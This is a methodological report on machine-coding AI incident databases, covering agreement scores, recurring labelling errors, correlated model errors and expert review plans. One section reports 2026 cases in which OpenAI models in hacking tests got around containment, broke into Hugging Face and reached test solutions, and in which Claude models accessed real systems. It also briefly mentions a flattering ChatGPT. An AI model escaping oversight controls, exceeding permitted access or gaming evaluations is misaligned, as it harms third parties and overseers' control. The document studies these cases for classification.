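| MIT pilot | Eight models, of which Claude Opus 4.6 did best | Ten incidents, two people | 0.31 for severity, 0.56 for EU risk level (both weighted) | Opus 4.6 matched or beat the baseline on all five taxonomies after prompt changes | Consensus answer key, and the same ten incidents used for tuning |
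| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, workplace or not | GPT-5 | 100 incidents, two people | 0.79 | 0.66, then 0.85 after prompt changes | Second score from the same incidents |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | GPT-4 Turbo | 200 cases, three people | 93% for actions, 90% for who took them | 87% and 79% | Five shared cases per pair of people |
| Bieringer and colleagues | ChatGPT, version not given | Five incidents for the human baseline | 0.71 (Jaccard) | About 0.55 | Size of the model's sample not given |
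| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | 17 incidents, two expert raters | 7.17 out of 10 for human labels | 7.73 out of 10 for the model's labels | Different incidents in each group |

### Better models, easier labels or weaker tests

The difference in the table between ChatGPT's 0.55 and Opus 5.5's 0.92 doesn't show how much models have improved, because the two numbers measure different things and the newer study had a much more detailed codebook. Models have certainly improved, though. GPT-4 sometimes made up its own categories instead of using the list that Chen and colleagues gave it, a problem that the 2026 studies don't report.

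The choice of label can matter as much as the choice of model. In a single study, Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement with people ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 across labels, a wider spread than the gap between its full-match score for vehicles and Opus's 0.92. The two coders in *The Law of Stop* chose the same answer for 91% of incidents in a preliminary screening, 80% when identifying how someone had stopped the system, and 60% when judging feasibility. Provider names and lawsuits are easier to code because articles tend to state them outright. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* also treats its labels for journalistic reports as less reliable than those for technical security advisories.

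The choice of sample matters too, as a study outside AI incidents illustrates. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people and a model coded 200 written responses, 100 of them chosen at random. On all 200, the model's kappa was 0.91 with one person and 0.80 with the other, compared with 0.83 between the two people. On the random 100, the model's kappas fell to 0.71 and 0.66, while the kappa between the people was 0.80. The margins of error are wide, but these results suggest that the model is as good as a person on the full sample and worse on the random half. If the 0.92 for Opus didn't come from a random sample, it might also have been lower on one.

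A weak test can also make it look as if the model has improved. In the workplace study, kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.85 with a new prompt and a reused sample, even though the model was the same.

Isolating the effect of a better model requires running several models on the same incidents with the same labels. The MIT pilot did this, but with too few incidents to separate most of the models. In the larger test by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning made one model considerably better at classifying whether a human or an AI caused the incident, but made little difference to how well it classified EU risk levels. Better models seem to help with some labels much more than with others.

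The DISC corpus would suit further testing because its data, codebook and prompts are public. Two people could code a fresh random sample without seeing any machine labels, while an older and a newer model coded the same incidents from the same prompt. A few hundred incidents would be enough to give a human baseline for every common label and show which labels the newer model applies better.

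## Errors that recur in machine coding

An agreement score shows how often a model and a person chose the same label, but not which mistakes caused the disagreements. Mistakes that always go in the same direction distort the totals more than random ones, which partly cancel out. For AI incidents, the most worrying possible error is labelling an incident by its outcome when the category is meant to record its mechanism.

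### A voice-clone scam

Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice, phones her father to ask for bail money, and he pays. The outcome is stolen money, and the mechanism is misuse, because the voice-cloning tool worked as designed and someone used it to deceive. News stories usually lead with the money, so a model may code the mechanism as "theft" if that option is available. It may also choose "malfunction" because something plainly went wrong.

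The codebook in *Whose Risks Count?* handles this case well. The coder first writes one clause describing the system's purpose as the provider presents it, then compares that with the use that led to the harm. Whether the system worked doesn't affect the label, so if someone used it to cause harm, the label is misuse even when the system worked as designed.

The coder is also not allowed to copy the "purpose" field from the incident databases, because in misuse cases that field often records the misuser's aim. If the coder took "defrauding relatives" to be the tool's purpose, the scam would look like normal use.

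A model sometimes infers an incident's mechanism from its harm, which makes the mechanism field repeat the outcome field. Some overlap is natural, since most frauds really are misuse. But if every injury is coded as a "malfunction" and every break-in as an "attack", the model has probably made this error.

### AI agents that left their test environments

The disclosures of July 2026 are a harder case. OpenAI's technical report describes how its models, during internal tests of their hacking ability, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the models found a flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, and reached the test's solutions on Hugging Face's systems.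 The entry quotes Hugging Face's description of the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent".

This incident is a cyberattack if judged by its outcome, but no human attacker directed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to complete their evaluations. OpenAI also found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. Under the order of precedence proposed earlier, the mechanism is "malfunction" because the models behaved in a way OpenAI did not intend, and nobody turned them against OpenAI or used them to do harm.

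In the MIT domain taxonomy, the incident belongs under misinformation or system failures because nobody deliberately used the models to do harm. A coder might be tempted to choose subdomain 4.2, which covers cyberattacks, but *Whose Risks Count?* avoids this error by first asking who drove the event. "Attack on the AI system" would also be wrong because the AI was the attacker.

The best fit is then probably subdomain 7.1. The codebook defines it as a system acting against its operators' intent in pursuit of an objective, which matches OpenAI's account. The subdomain's name fits less well because it refers to an AI that pursues its own goals against those of people, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models seem to have stayed focused on their assigned tests rather than independent goals. A model that classifies the incident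 using only the subdomain's name could reasonably reject 7.1.

The Anthropic incidents produced similar headlines but had a different cause. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Each model was given a hacking exercise and told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected.

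The label "malfunction" is debatable here because the models were attempting their assigned task against targets they had reason to think were simulated. "Harm from normal operation", with human error as a contributing mechanism, fits at least as well. A coder who read only that AI models had hacked real companies would probably give the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents the same label.

The OECD's monitor has several 2026 entries about the Hugging Face break-in, and the machine-written reasons describe the cause differently:

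- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (21 July): malfunction
- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (25 July): malfunction and unauthorized use
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (28 July): malfunction or misuse
- *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (28 July): malfunction and misuse
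- *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (31 July): malfunction or failure in containment
- *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (6 September): malfunction and misuse

All six entries list economic or property harm and reputational harm, and only one adds a third type, but their explanations of how the harm came about vary. Three entries mention misuse, but none of them identifies anyone who misused the models.

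The model may have written "misuse" because the OECD's definition of an incident covers an AI system's "development, use or malfunction". The model only had to decide whether the definition applied, so it had no reason to choose between use and malfunction. This explanation is simpler than supposing that it wrote "misuse" because people normally hack on purpose. Anyone who later tried to extract causes from these texts would be relying on the wording of a model that had not been asked to identify them.

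### Whether the error is systematic

There is little evidence that models consistently code outcome in place of mechanism. In *Whose Risks Count?*, two models agreed less on where the harm arose than on the type of risk, as one would expect if mechanisms are hard to code. But disagreement doesn't show which way the errors went, and the risk types mix outcomes with mechanisms. Mengesha and colleagues found the opposite pattern in one test, where their model fell furthest behind people on a question about outcome, namely whether a self-driving vehicle had caused injury or damage.

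The models in MIT's pilot did best on the causal taxonomy, which is the main evidence against a systematic error. But that taxonomy is an easy test. On the 988 incidents discussed earlier, a coder who always answered "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment" would match about three-quarters of the tracker's causal labels.

People also label by outcome. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes. Bajaj had constructed 14 of the failures as composites from company experience. A machine-learning engineer then labelled 20 of the 50 independently, using only the class definitions and the descriptions, and agreed with Bajaj on all 20 (kappa = 1.00). In two of those cases, a model had invented legal citations or legal advice. Bajaj notes that the mechanism was hallucination, which would put them under "model drift", but both annotators chose "safety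 and compliance" because the consequence was legal liability.

The codebook's definitions probably explain both annotators' choices. Bajaj defines "model drift" as a shift in a model's outputs over time, which doesn't describe a chatbot inventing a court case. The definition of "safety and compliance" is based partly on the legal or reputational risk a failure creates, which encourages coders to look at the consequence. Both annotators arguably followed the codebook correctly, but its categories mix outcomes with mechanisms.

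The perfect kappa is also a warning, because two coders who both label by outcome will agree with each other. (With only 20 incidents, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 84%.)

A direct test of whether models label incidents by outcome instead of mechanism would use incidents where the two point to different labels, with similar numbers of each kind, and count the errors in each direction. In the constructed table of 100 incidents, the model mistook misuse for theft far more often than the reverse, but there were five times as many misuse cases to get wrong. For now, it is reasonable to treat this error as a known risk that each project should test for, without assuming that every model makes it.

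### Three possible causes

When a model gives an outcome instead of a mechanism, the cause may be the report, the codebook or the model itself, and each needs a different remedy.

Incident reports often don't say what caused the incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases don't systematically record the information needed to identify causes. Investigators would want an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Companies share little of this voluntarily, and they may not know the cause themselves. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest which changes might have combined to cause this.

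The mechanism can also become known only after the first reports. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026. According to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*, the company knew at first that an autonomous system was responsible but not that OpenAI was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Until then, a careful coder could not have known whether a criminal had sent the agent, so the right label was "unclear from the report".

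An entry in the OECD's monitor that began with the 16 July announcement would have stopped accepting new articles a day before OpenAI's statement. Outside researchers published a technical reconstruction as late as 25 September. Dating each label and recoding incidents when new reports arrive would help, but a better prompt can't supply facts that nobody has published.

Even when a report describes the mechanism, the codebook may be ambiguous, as with Bajaj's classes and the name of subdomain 7.1. The remedy is a rule that decides such cases, such as asking the coder who drove the event before showing any list of mechanisms. A fraudster drove the voice-clone scam, hackers working against Meta drove the Instagram takeovers, and nobody drove the Hugging Face break-in. The coder can then label these "misuse", "attack on the AI system" and "malfunction", respectively, without referring to what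 the victims lost.

The model may also rely too much on the headline or opening paragraph. This is plausible because the harm usually appears there, but no published study seems to have tested it on incident reports. Researchers could test it by removing the headline and opening from articles that explain the cause further down, then running the same prompt again. If the mechanism label changes even though every fact about the cause is still there, the model was relying on the headline or opening. Requiring a quotation about the cause, separate from the quotation about the harm, should make this error less common.

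Headlines can't explain every such error. The title of the monitor's 31 July entry mentions security breaches, and its summary reports unauthorized access at Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal. Yet the monitor classified the event as a hazard on the grounds that there was "no indication of realized harm". The monitor classifies articles one at a time but writes the summary from several, so the classifying model may have read an article that mostly discussed OpenAI's investigation.

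A small human check can usually separate the three causes. Two people read exactly the text that the model received and choose a mechanism independently, each copying out the passage that supports it:

- If neither can find a passage, the report lacks the mechanism.
- If they find passages but choose different labels, the codebook needs a rule.
- If they agree with each other but not with the model, the fault is probably in the model or the prompt.

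The passages matter because, as Bajaj's study shows, two people can agree on a label that describes only the consequence.

### Composite narratives counted as events

The most striking error in the published work arose when Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots encouraging self-harm and used software to estimate how many conversations each entry involved. The software found two matching entries for 2024, with a total of two conversations, and 12 for 2025, with a total of between 10,014 and 110,025. Taken literally, those totals mean that the harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

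The researchers then read the 12 entries. Six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three were composite narratives, and two of those accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The number of individual cases rose from two to six.

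OpenAI's statement shouldn't have counted toward the total, even as an aggregate, because it described how many people were in distress, while the question was how often a chatbot had responded badly to them.

This error is fairly easy to spot because one or two entries account for almost the whole total. Another sign is a large gap between the low and high estimates, which here differed by a factor of 11.

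The prompt made the error more likely by requiring whole-number estimates for every incident. A better method would first classify each text as describing a single event or continuing episode, a test, or a pattern across many cases, and then add up numbers only for the single events. The prompt also needs to allow "not countable" as an answer.

The software had one useful safeguard, a rule against reporting a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches. That rule should have blocked the comparison because 2024 had only two, but one more match that year would have been enough to allow it.

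Instructions for grouping records don't necessarily prevent errors. *Whose Risks Count?* requires the model to keep round-up articles separate from the events they mention, so that a round-up doesn't merge several real incidents into one. But under these rules, a round-up of harms that really happened could pass the screening step and be counted as an incident of its own.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how quickly such entries accumulate. Besides the six listed above, the monitor has at least four more that cover it:

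- *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (6 August) reports further details of the same events.
- *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (10 August) is a round-up covering four companies.
- *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (19 August) is about OpenAI's later pause in development and testing.
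- *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (23 August) is a round-up covering three companies.

The AI Incident Database records the break-in as a single incident with 12 reports. *Whose Risks Count?* looks for duplicates among records up to 45 days apart, a window that would allow the first nine of the monitor's ten entries to be compared with one another. A longer window also means comparing more unrelated events, so the model that compares them has to be reliable.

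### Who built, deployed or attacked the system

Models and databases often confuse the roles of the parties to an incident. For example, the AI Incident Database lists the hackers in the Instagram case as deployers alongside Meta. A model that copies that field will count the hackers as operators of Meta's chatbot. Because of this error, the data include deployers such as "scammers" or "hackers", and companies listed as deployers of products they had never used.

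*Whose Risks Count?* has the model assign each role from the articles, with rules for several cases that would otherwise be hard to code. A company that tests its own model before release is both provider and deployer, so OpenAI has both roles in the Hugging Face case. When someone uses a chatbot privately, there is no deployer. The deployer of a deepfake is whoever made it, not a web page that only republishes it.

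The rules are still ambiguous in places. Someone who runs a scam for money doesn't count as a private user, which makes the voice-cloning fraudster a deployer. But the codebook's field for who misused the system lists "fraudster" as an example of a third party, a separate option from deployer. Two careful coders could therefore choose different values for the same fraudster, which might be one reason agreement on deployers was so unstable in that study. A separate "attacker or misuser" role, filled in before the others, would remove most of the ambiguity.

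### Plausible details that are not in the report

Language models sometimes add details that fit the story but don't appear in the text. MIT lists this among the known weaknesses of its tracker, without saying how often it happens. A likely example is the monitor's 28 July entry on the breach of Hugging Face and other platforms. The reason given for the classification names ChatGPT as the AI system, but ChatGPT didn't do the hacking. The entry's summary mentions two OpenAI models, which Axios identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The article may well have mentioned ChatGPT, because journalists often introduce OpenAI as the company behind it.

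Errors of this kind shift incidents in the totals from obscure or unnamed products to well-known ones, which makes the well-known products look more dangerous. Software can catch the crudest cases by checking whether every name, date and number in the model's output appears in the source. This check would probably miss the ChatGPT error, because the source may mention ChatGPT in a different role.

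Requiring a quotation for each value also helps prevent guessing, as long as the model can answer "unknown" when there isn't one. A model could easily guess who made the robot in the Amazon bear-spray incident, but the record in *Whose Risks Count?* names Amazon only as the deployer and gives the maker as "unknown" because the sources don't identify it.

The codebook also forbids outside knowledge, but a model may have learned about a famous incident during training, and the instruction doesn't remove that knowledge. Researchers can check for this by replacing the company names in a few reports with invented ones. If the model still supplies facts about the real company, it isn't relying on the text alone.

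### Bunched severity scores

MIT also warns that models tend to use only part of a rating scale. Standard agreement statistics can hide this. Suppose people rate 100 incidents for severity, with 20 at each level from 1 to 5. A model gives the same ratings, except that it turns every 1 into a 2 and every 5 into a 4. Exact agreement is 60%, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.86, which Landis and Koch would call almost perfect. But the model has put no incidents at the highest level, where people put 20, and has doubled the number at level 4.

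The simplest way to find errors where a model bunches its ratings at one level is to plot them next to human ratings of the same incidents. The model's ratings alone aren't enough, because the incidents themselves may cluster at that level.

Vague level descriptions such as "moderate" and "significant" probably contribute to the problem. For countable harms, it should help to have the model extract the number of deaths and injuries and the amount of money lost, then have ordinary software convert those figures into a level. Psychological harm and damage to democracy can't be converted this way, so the prompt can instead describe a real incident at each level.

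### Legal risk tiers

The models in MIT's pilot had the most trouble with the EU AI Act's risk levels. These levels depend largely on what a system is for, so a coder who judges by the outcome will often choose the wrong one.

An ordinary voice-cloning tool mainly faces transparency duties, which correspond to the "limited" level, even if a fraudster uses it to steal a pensioner's savings. Software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, even if the only reported harm is one rejected candidate. A model that judged by harm would rate the first too high and the second too low. That would fit the mix of high and low errors in the pilot, although MIT attributes them to confusion between the definitions.

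If the model bases its risk levels on harm, they will closely follow its severity scores, and the same product will get different levels in different incidents. The second sign is easier to check, because a hiring tool used for the same purpose should keep the same level even if one applicant was treated worse than another.

MIT reduced the errors on its ten incidents by clarifying the prompt. A more thorough change would be to have the model first identify the system's intended purpose, with a quotation, and then compare that purpose with the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. If the report doesn't state the purpose, the model would code the level as "unclear". The prompt also needs a separate value for general-purpose models, because the Act has different rules for them. Without one, a coder would have to assign the models that broke into Hugging Face to one of four levels designed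 for other kinds of system.

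## What an expert must still check

Better prompts can prevent some of these errors, but an expert still needs to make several judgements. Some come before classification, such as deciding whether a report describes an actual event. Others concern labels that models often get wrong or whose errors would badly mislead readers. Experts rarely have time to read every report, so whoever runs the classification has to decide which ones to give them and whether to show them the model's answer first.

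### Judgements that come before any category

The AI Incident Database's editing guide, which Atherton and McGregor revised on 1 October 2026, is probably the most detailed public procedure for deciding whether a report counts as an incident. Editors check whether there was a specific event, whether it involved an identifiable AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. A mistake here usually matters more than a wrong label because it adds an incident to the totals or removes one.

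An event is specific only if an editor can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. Studies that report only a pattern belong in a separate class called "issues". The database nevertheless contains composite narratives, including the two that inflated the self-harm estimates, so reviewers should check even records that an editor has approved. A complaint also doesn't become an incident just because many people make it. If thousands of people report that a chatbot is down, the outage counts only if it caused consequential harm, such as interrupting emergency care.

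For causation, editors apply the but-for test described earlier. The system doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one, and an omission or delegated authority can count as well as an action or output. A cloned voice that persuades a father to send bail money passes easily, because he probably would not have believed a stranger. A phishing email that a criminal polished with ChatGPT is harder to judge, because criminals wrote convincing phishing emails before chatbots existed and the victim might have clicked anyway. Atherton and McGregor give no figure for how often two editors applying the test reach the same answer, so recording the reason for each close decision is worthwhile.

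To check whether an event is already on file, editors search for the people, companies and systems involved, alternate spellings, places, court cases and distinctive phrases. A lawsuit, recall or apology that follows an event is normally a later stage of the same incident. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is another report on the original incident.

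Software can propose matches, but a person should confirm them. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate records, and their curator reviewed every proposed match. They merged 115 duplicates, which would otherwise have made the registry 24% larger. They also quarantined 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a supporting source.

Finally, an expert must check whether the source reports material as AI-generated or only as suspected to be. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against treating "digitally altered" as "AI-generated" or relying on an unreliable detection tool. A model could easily lose this distinction when it summarises an article, turning "a suspected deepfake" into "a deepfake", and any later step that uses only the summary can't recover it. If the claim is contested, the record should attribute it to whoever made it. If later reporting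 shows the claim has no support, editors may have to reclassify the incident or remove it.

The guide also has rules for editors who use AI tools. They must open the source behind every citation, quotation, date and link that a tool supplies, and separate what the source reports from what they infer themselves. They may not guess a system's developer from its visual style or market share. Before publishing, they reread the title and description against the main source. The guide lists five biases to watch for:

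| Bias | How it affects incident records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The editor trusts a machine-written summary or suggested name | Open the source and check every important field |
| Confirmation | A weak allegation seems convincing because it fits the editor's view of a company or country | Look for contrary reporting and ask what evidence would change the classification |
| Cultural | The editor applies one country's ideas of privacy, speech or harm everywhere | Use local reporting |
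| Availability | Famous and English-language cases crowd out others | Search local outlets, regulators' notices and other languages |
| Hindsight | A later verdict or recall makes the risk look obvious from the start | Record what people knew at each stage |

### Which labels go to a person

An expert should check disputed mechanisms and intent. Articles often report what a prosecutor or plaintiff alleges about someone's motives, and a model may code the allegation as fact. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing wrongdoing as alleged even after a settlement if nobody admitted it. They also warn that an account's language or themes don't establish that a government controls it.

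A legal expert needs to set the legal risk tiers, but doesn't need to review every incident. The EU's tiers depend mainly on a system's purpose, so the expert can set the tier once for each type of system, such as software for screening job applicants, and apply it to every incident involving that type.

An expert should also read every incident that the model rated at the highest severity level. There are usually few of them, and journalists and officials are most likely to cite them. This review finds only ratings that are too high, so it would miss a fatal accident that the model rated as minor.

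Finally, an expert should read incidents on which different models, or repeated runs of one model, disagree. Disagreements are easy to detect, but many errors occur without them. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two AI coders applied 20 labels to texts from education, law, sociology and medicine. The coders' kappa with each other exceeded 0.85 on every label, but their F1 scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.68. Their average accuracy was 0.60 on cases where they disagreed or one answered "undecidable". F1 and accuracy aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is small enough to suggest that the coders also made many errors when they agreed. Both coders ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and two copies of one model tend to agree anyway.

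An expert most needs to see the cases on which the models disagree, and making the models discuss each case until they agree would hide them. When Kim and Mitchell tried such discussions, the coding that followed was more accurate where the coders had resolved fewer of their disagreements.

### Why unanimous cases need checking

A label can still be wrong when three models agree on it, because models tend to make the same errors. If their errors were independent, three models that are each wrong 8% of the time would all be wrong together in only about one in 2,000 cases.

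Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to the same question. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar{\rho}$, was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

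$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

With three models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so the third model's vote adds much less evidence than it appears to.

Using models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The errors of smaller, openly available models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But a majority vote of six leading models and five smaller ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A weaker model may therefore be more useful for flagging cases to review than for voting on the label.

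Shared errors are also common in text coding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared models' labels with human labels of politicians' tweets as civil or uncivil. Five configurations of generative models, including GPT-5.5 mini, all mislabeled the same 298 tweets, 10.3% of the total. The paper's other figures imply that up to 16% of the unanimous labels were wrong. The five configurations unanimously mislabeled 21% of the uncivil tweets but only 8% of the much more common civil ones. If incident coding works the same way, the rate of unanimous errors will be highest in the rare categories.

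Models often make the same mistake even when there are more than two labels to choose from, so comparing their answers won't reveal every error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. More accurate models had more errors in common. An expert therefore has to read a random sample of the incidents on which all the models agree.

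### Labelling before seeing the model's answer

In the Agent Incident Registry, one curator assigned or settled the initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records for completeness and correctness with those labels in view. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this was not independent coding and report no agreement figure. This kind of review is good for finding a missing field or a wrong date, but it can't show whether a second person would have chosen the same labels independently. Blind labelling of even 100 records would have given an estimate of agreement.

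When the first labels come from a model, reviewers tend to accept them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label themes in quotations from community conversations, with five people reading each quotation. When workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%.

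The suggestions also distorted the results. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers compared its unchanged labels with those of people who had seen its suggestions. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19. In an incident database, the same effect would make a category of harm look nearly five times as common because of how the labels were reviewed. The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

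In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested which errors reviewers miss. They planted errors in emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, then asked 2,784 people to check the figures. The reviewers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Confusing "misuse" with "malfunction" is much more like the second kind of error. No group did the task without suggested figures, so the 31% may partly reflect how hard the rules were.

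Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make them more careful, and offering a bonus for accuracy made no real difference. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. Reviewers flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct value, but overall accuracy hardly changed because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A review form should therefore require the same work, such as a supporting quotation, whether or not the expert agrees with the model.

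Both experiments used online workers, and experts may defer less. But blind labelling costs little extra, so it makes sense to use it anyway:

1. The expert reads the text that the models received, without seeing their labels or knowing whether they agreed.
2. The expert answers the questions about the event and the AI's role, chooses a label and copies out the supporting passage.
3. The expert then sees the models' labels and reasons and makes a final decision.
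4. The database stores the blind label, the final label and the reason for any change.

The blind label is for measuring agreement, and the final label goes into the database. The reviewer in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* worked in this order, as did the annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers. The third step is worth keeping because models sometimes identify clues that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt*, a model linked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to a vegetarian speaker, a connection that human annotators had missed.

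Blind labelling doesn't fix an ambiguous codebook. Both annotators in Bajaj's study still labelled by consequence.

### A review plan for 1,000 incidents

Suppose three models have each chosen a primary mechanism for 1,000 incidents. All three agree on 700, two agree on 220, and all three differ on 80. Assume an expert needs 12 minutes to read an incident and label it blind. The actual time depends on how many articles each incident has, so a team should time itself on about 20 incidents first.

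| Group | Incidents | Review | Readings | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models differ | 80 | Two experts read each one | 160 | 32 |
| Two models agree | 220 | One expert reads each one | 220 | 44 |
| All agree, and the incident has the highest severity or a banned use under the EU AI Act | 50 | One expert reads each one | 50 | 10 |
| All agree, other incidents | 650 | One expert reads a random 150 | 150 | 30 |
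| Settling differences | About 120 of the above | Five minutes of expert time each | – | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **500 incidents read** | **580** | **126** |

One expert reading all 1,000 incidents once would need 200 hours. The plan saves 74 of those hours and gives the hardest cases a second reader. Experts should receive the incidents in random order so they can't tell which group each came from.

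Two experts read each of the 80 contested incidents because one expert's label isn't reliable enough to check a model against. People disagreed with each other in the test by Mengesha and colleagues. The two experts will probably disagree often on these incidents, so their agreement rate won't be a fair human baseline for the whole collection. With ten more hours, a second expert could label 50 incidents from the random sample, which would give a rough baseline for ordinary cases.

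If the expert finds nine wrong labels in the random sample of 150, the error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 11%. The full set of 650 incidents probably has about 39 errors, but could have as few as 20 or as many as 70. Correcting the nine leaves about 30 errors in the 500 incidents that nobody has read. Even if the expert finds no errors, the true rate could still be about 2%, or 13 incidents.

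The team should decide in advance what error rate would require more work. It should also check whether the errors mostly go in one direction. If seven of the nine errors are attacks that the models labeled as malfunctions, the team should clarify the rule for distinguishing the two, run the models again and review every report that all the models labeled as a malfunction.

The expert should check rare labels more thoroughly. If the models agreed on "harm from normal operation" for only 12 of the 650 incidents, a random sample of 150 would include about three of them, so the expert should read all 12. The expert must exclude these extra readings from the 6% estimate because they weren't chosen at random.

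A team with less time should read fewer of the 220 partly agreed incidents before it cuts the random sample. Reading only half of them would save 22 hours, and the labels left unchecked would still be marked as doubtful. Without the random sample, nobody would know how many errors the largest group contains.

The plan takes a lot of expert time for large collections. With 10,000 incidents in the same proportions, a random sample of 150 would still measure the error rate among ordinary unanimous cases almost as precisely, but reading all the incidents on which the models disagreed would take 760 hours. It would be better to read a few hundred of them, find the codebook rules that cause the most trouble, and rerun the models before sending anything else to an expert.

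### What an expert cannot repair

An expert can't supply a mechanism that no public report states. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that outsiders can't get, such as a company's unpublished logs, from information that nobody can get because the system never recorded it or someone destroyed it. They therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

The but-for test has a similar limit, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. Clearer definitions and more examples reduce disagreement between experts about such questions, but in Paeth and colleagues' experience they don't eliminate it.

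An expert who knows the technology may still be able to name a likely cause. The Goals, Methods, and Failures codebook separates known causes from likely ones, which keeps an expert's guess from looking the same in the data as a cause the company confirmed. It also stores the relevant passage and the coder's reasoning, so later editors can upgrade or downgrade the label if new evidence appears.

Extra review time is wasted on incidents whose reports have no passage about the cause. If 20 of the 80 contested incidents in the plan are like this, a second expert would spend four hours on them and probably learn nothing new. It is better for the first reader to mark the mechanism "unclear from the report" and note what is missing, so an editor can reopen the incident if a court filing or technical investigation supplies it.

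## Using machine-coded counts without being misled

Most people who use incident data see only totals, which can be badly wrong even when most labels are right, because labeling errors don't always cancel out. A model that labels 50 frauds as malfunctions and 50 malfunctions as frauds gets both totals right despite making 100 errors, but a model whose only errors are labeling 50 malfunctions as frauds counts 50 too many frauds.

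Classification errors can bias counts. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021) call this misclassification bias in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, and warn that it can be large even when the classifier is accurate. Classification errors also distort comparisons between groups. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated an analysis with labels that were 90% accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

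### Correcting a count with precision and recall

Suppose the 100 incidents in the constructed table from the discussion of agreement were a random sample, and the model now labels another 1,000 of the same kind. It again puts 22% under theft, so it reports 220 thefts. In the sample, its precision for theft was 9/22 and its recall was 9/10:

$$220 \times \frac{9}{22} \div \frac{9}{10} = 100$$

Multiplying by precision removes the false thefts and leaves 90. Dividing by recall adds the thefts that the model missed. Because both rates come from the same sample, the 9s cancel, and the correction is the same as multiplying by 10/22, the human's theft count divided by the model's.

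This works if the human labels are right and the sample is random. The estimate is also less exact than it looks, because the sample contains only ten thefts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 150.

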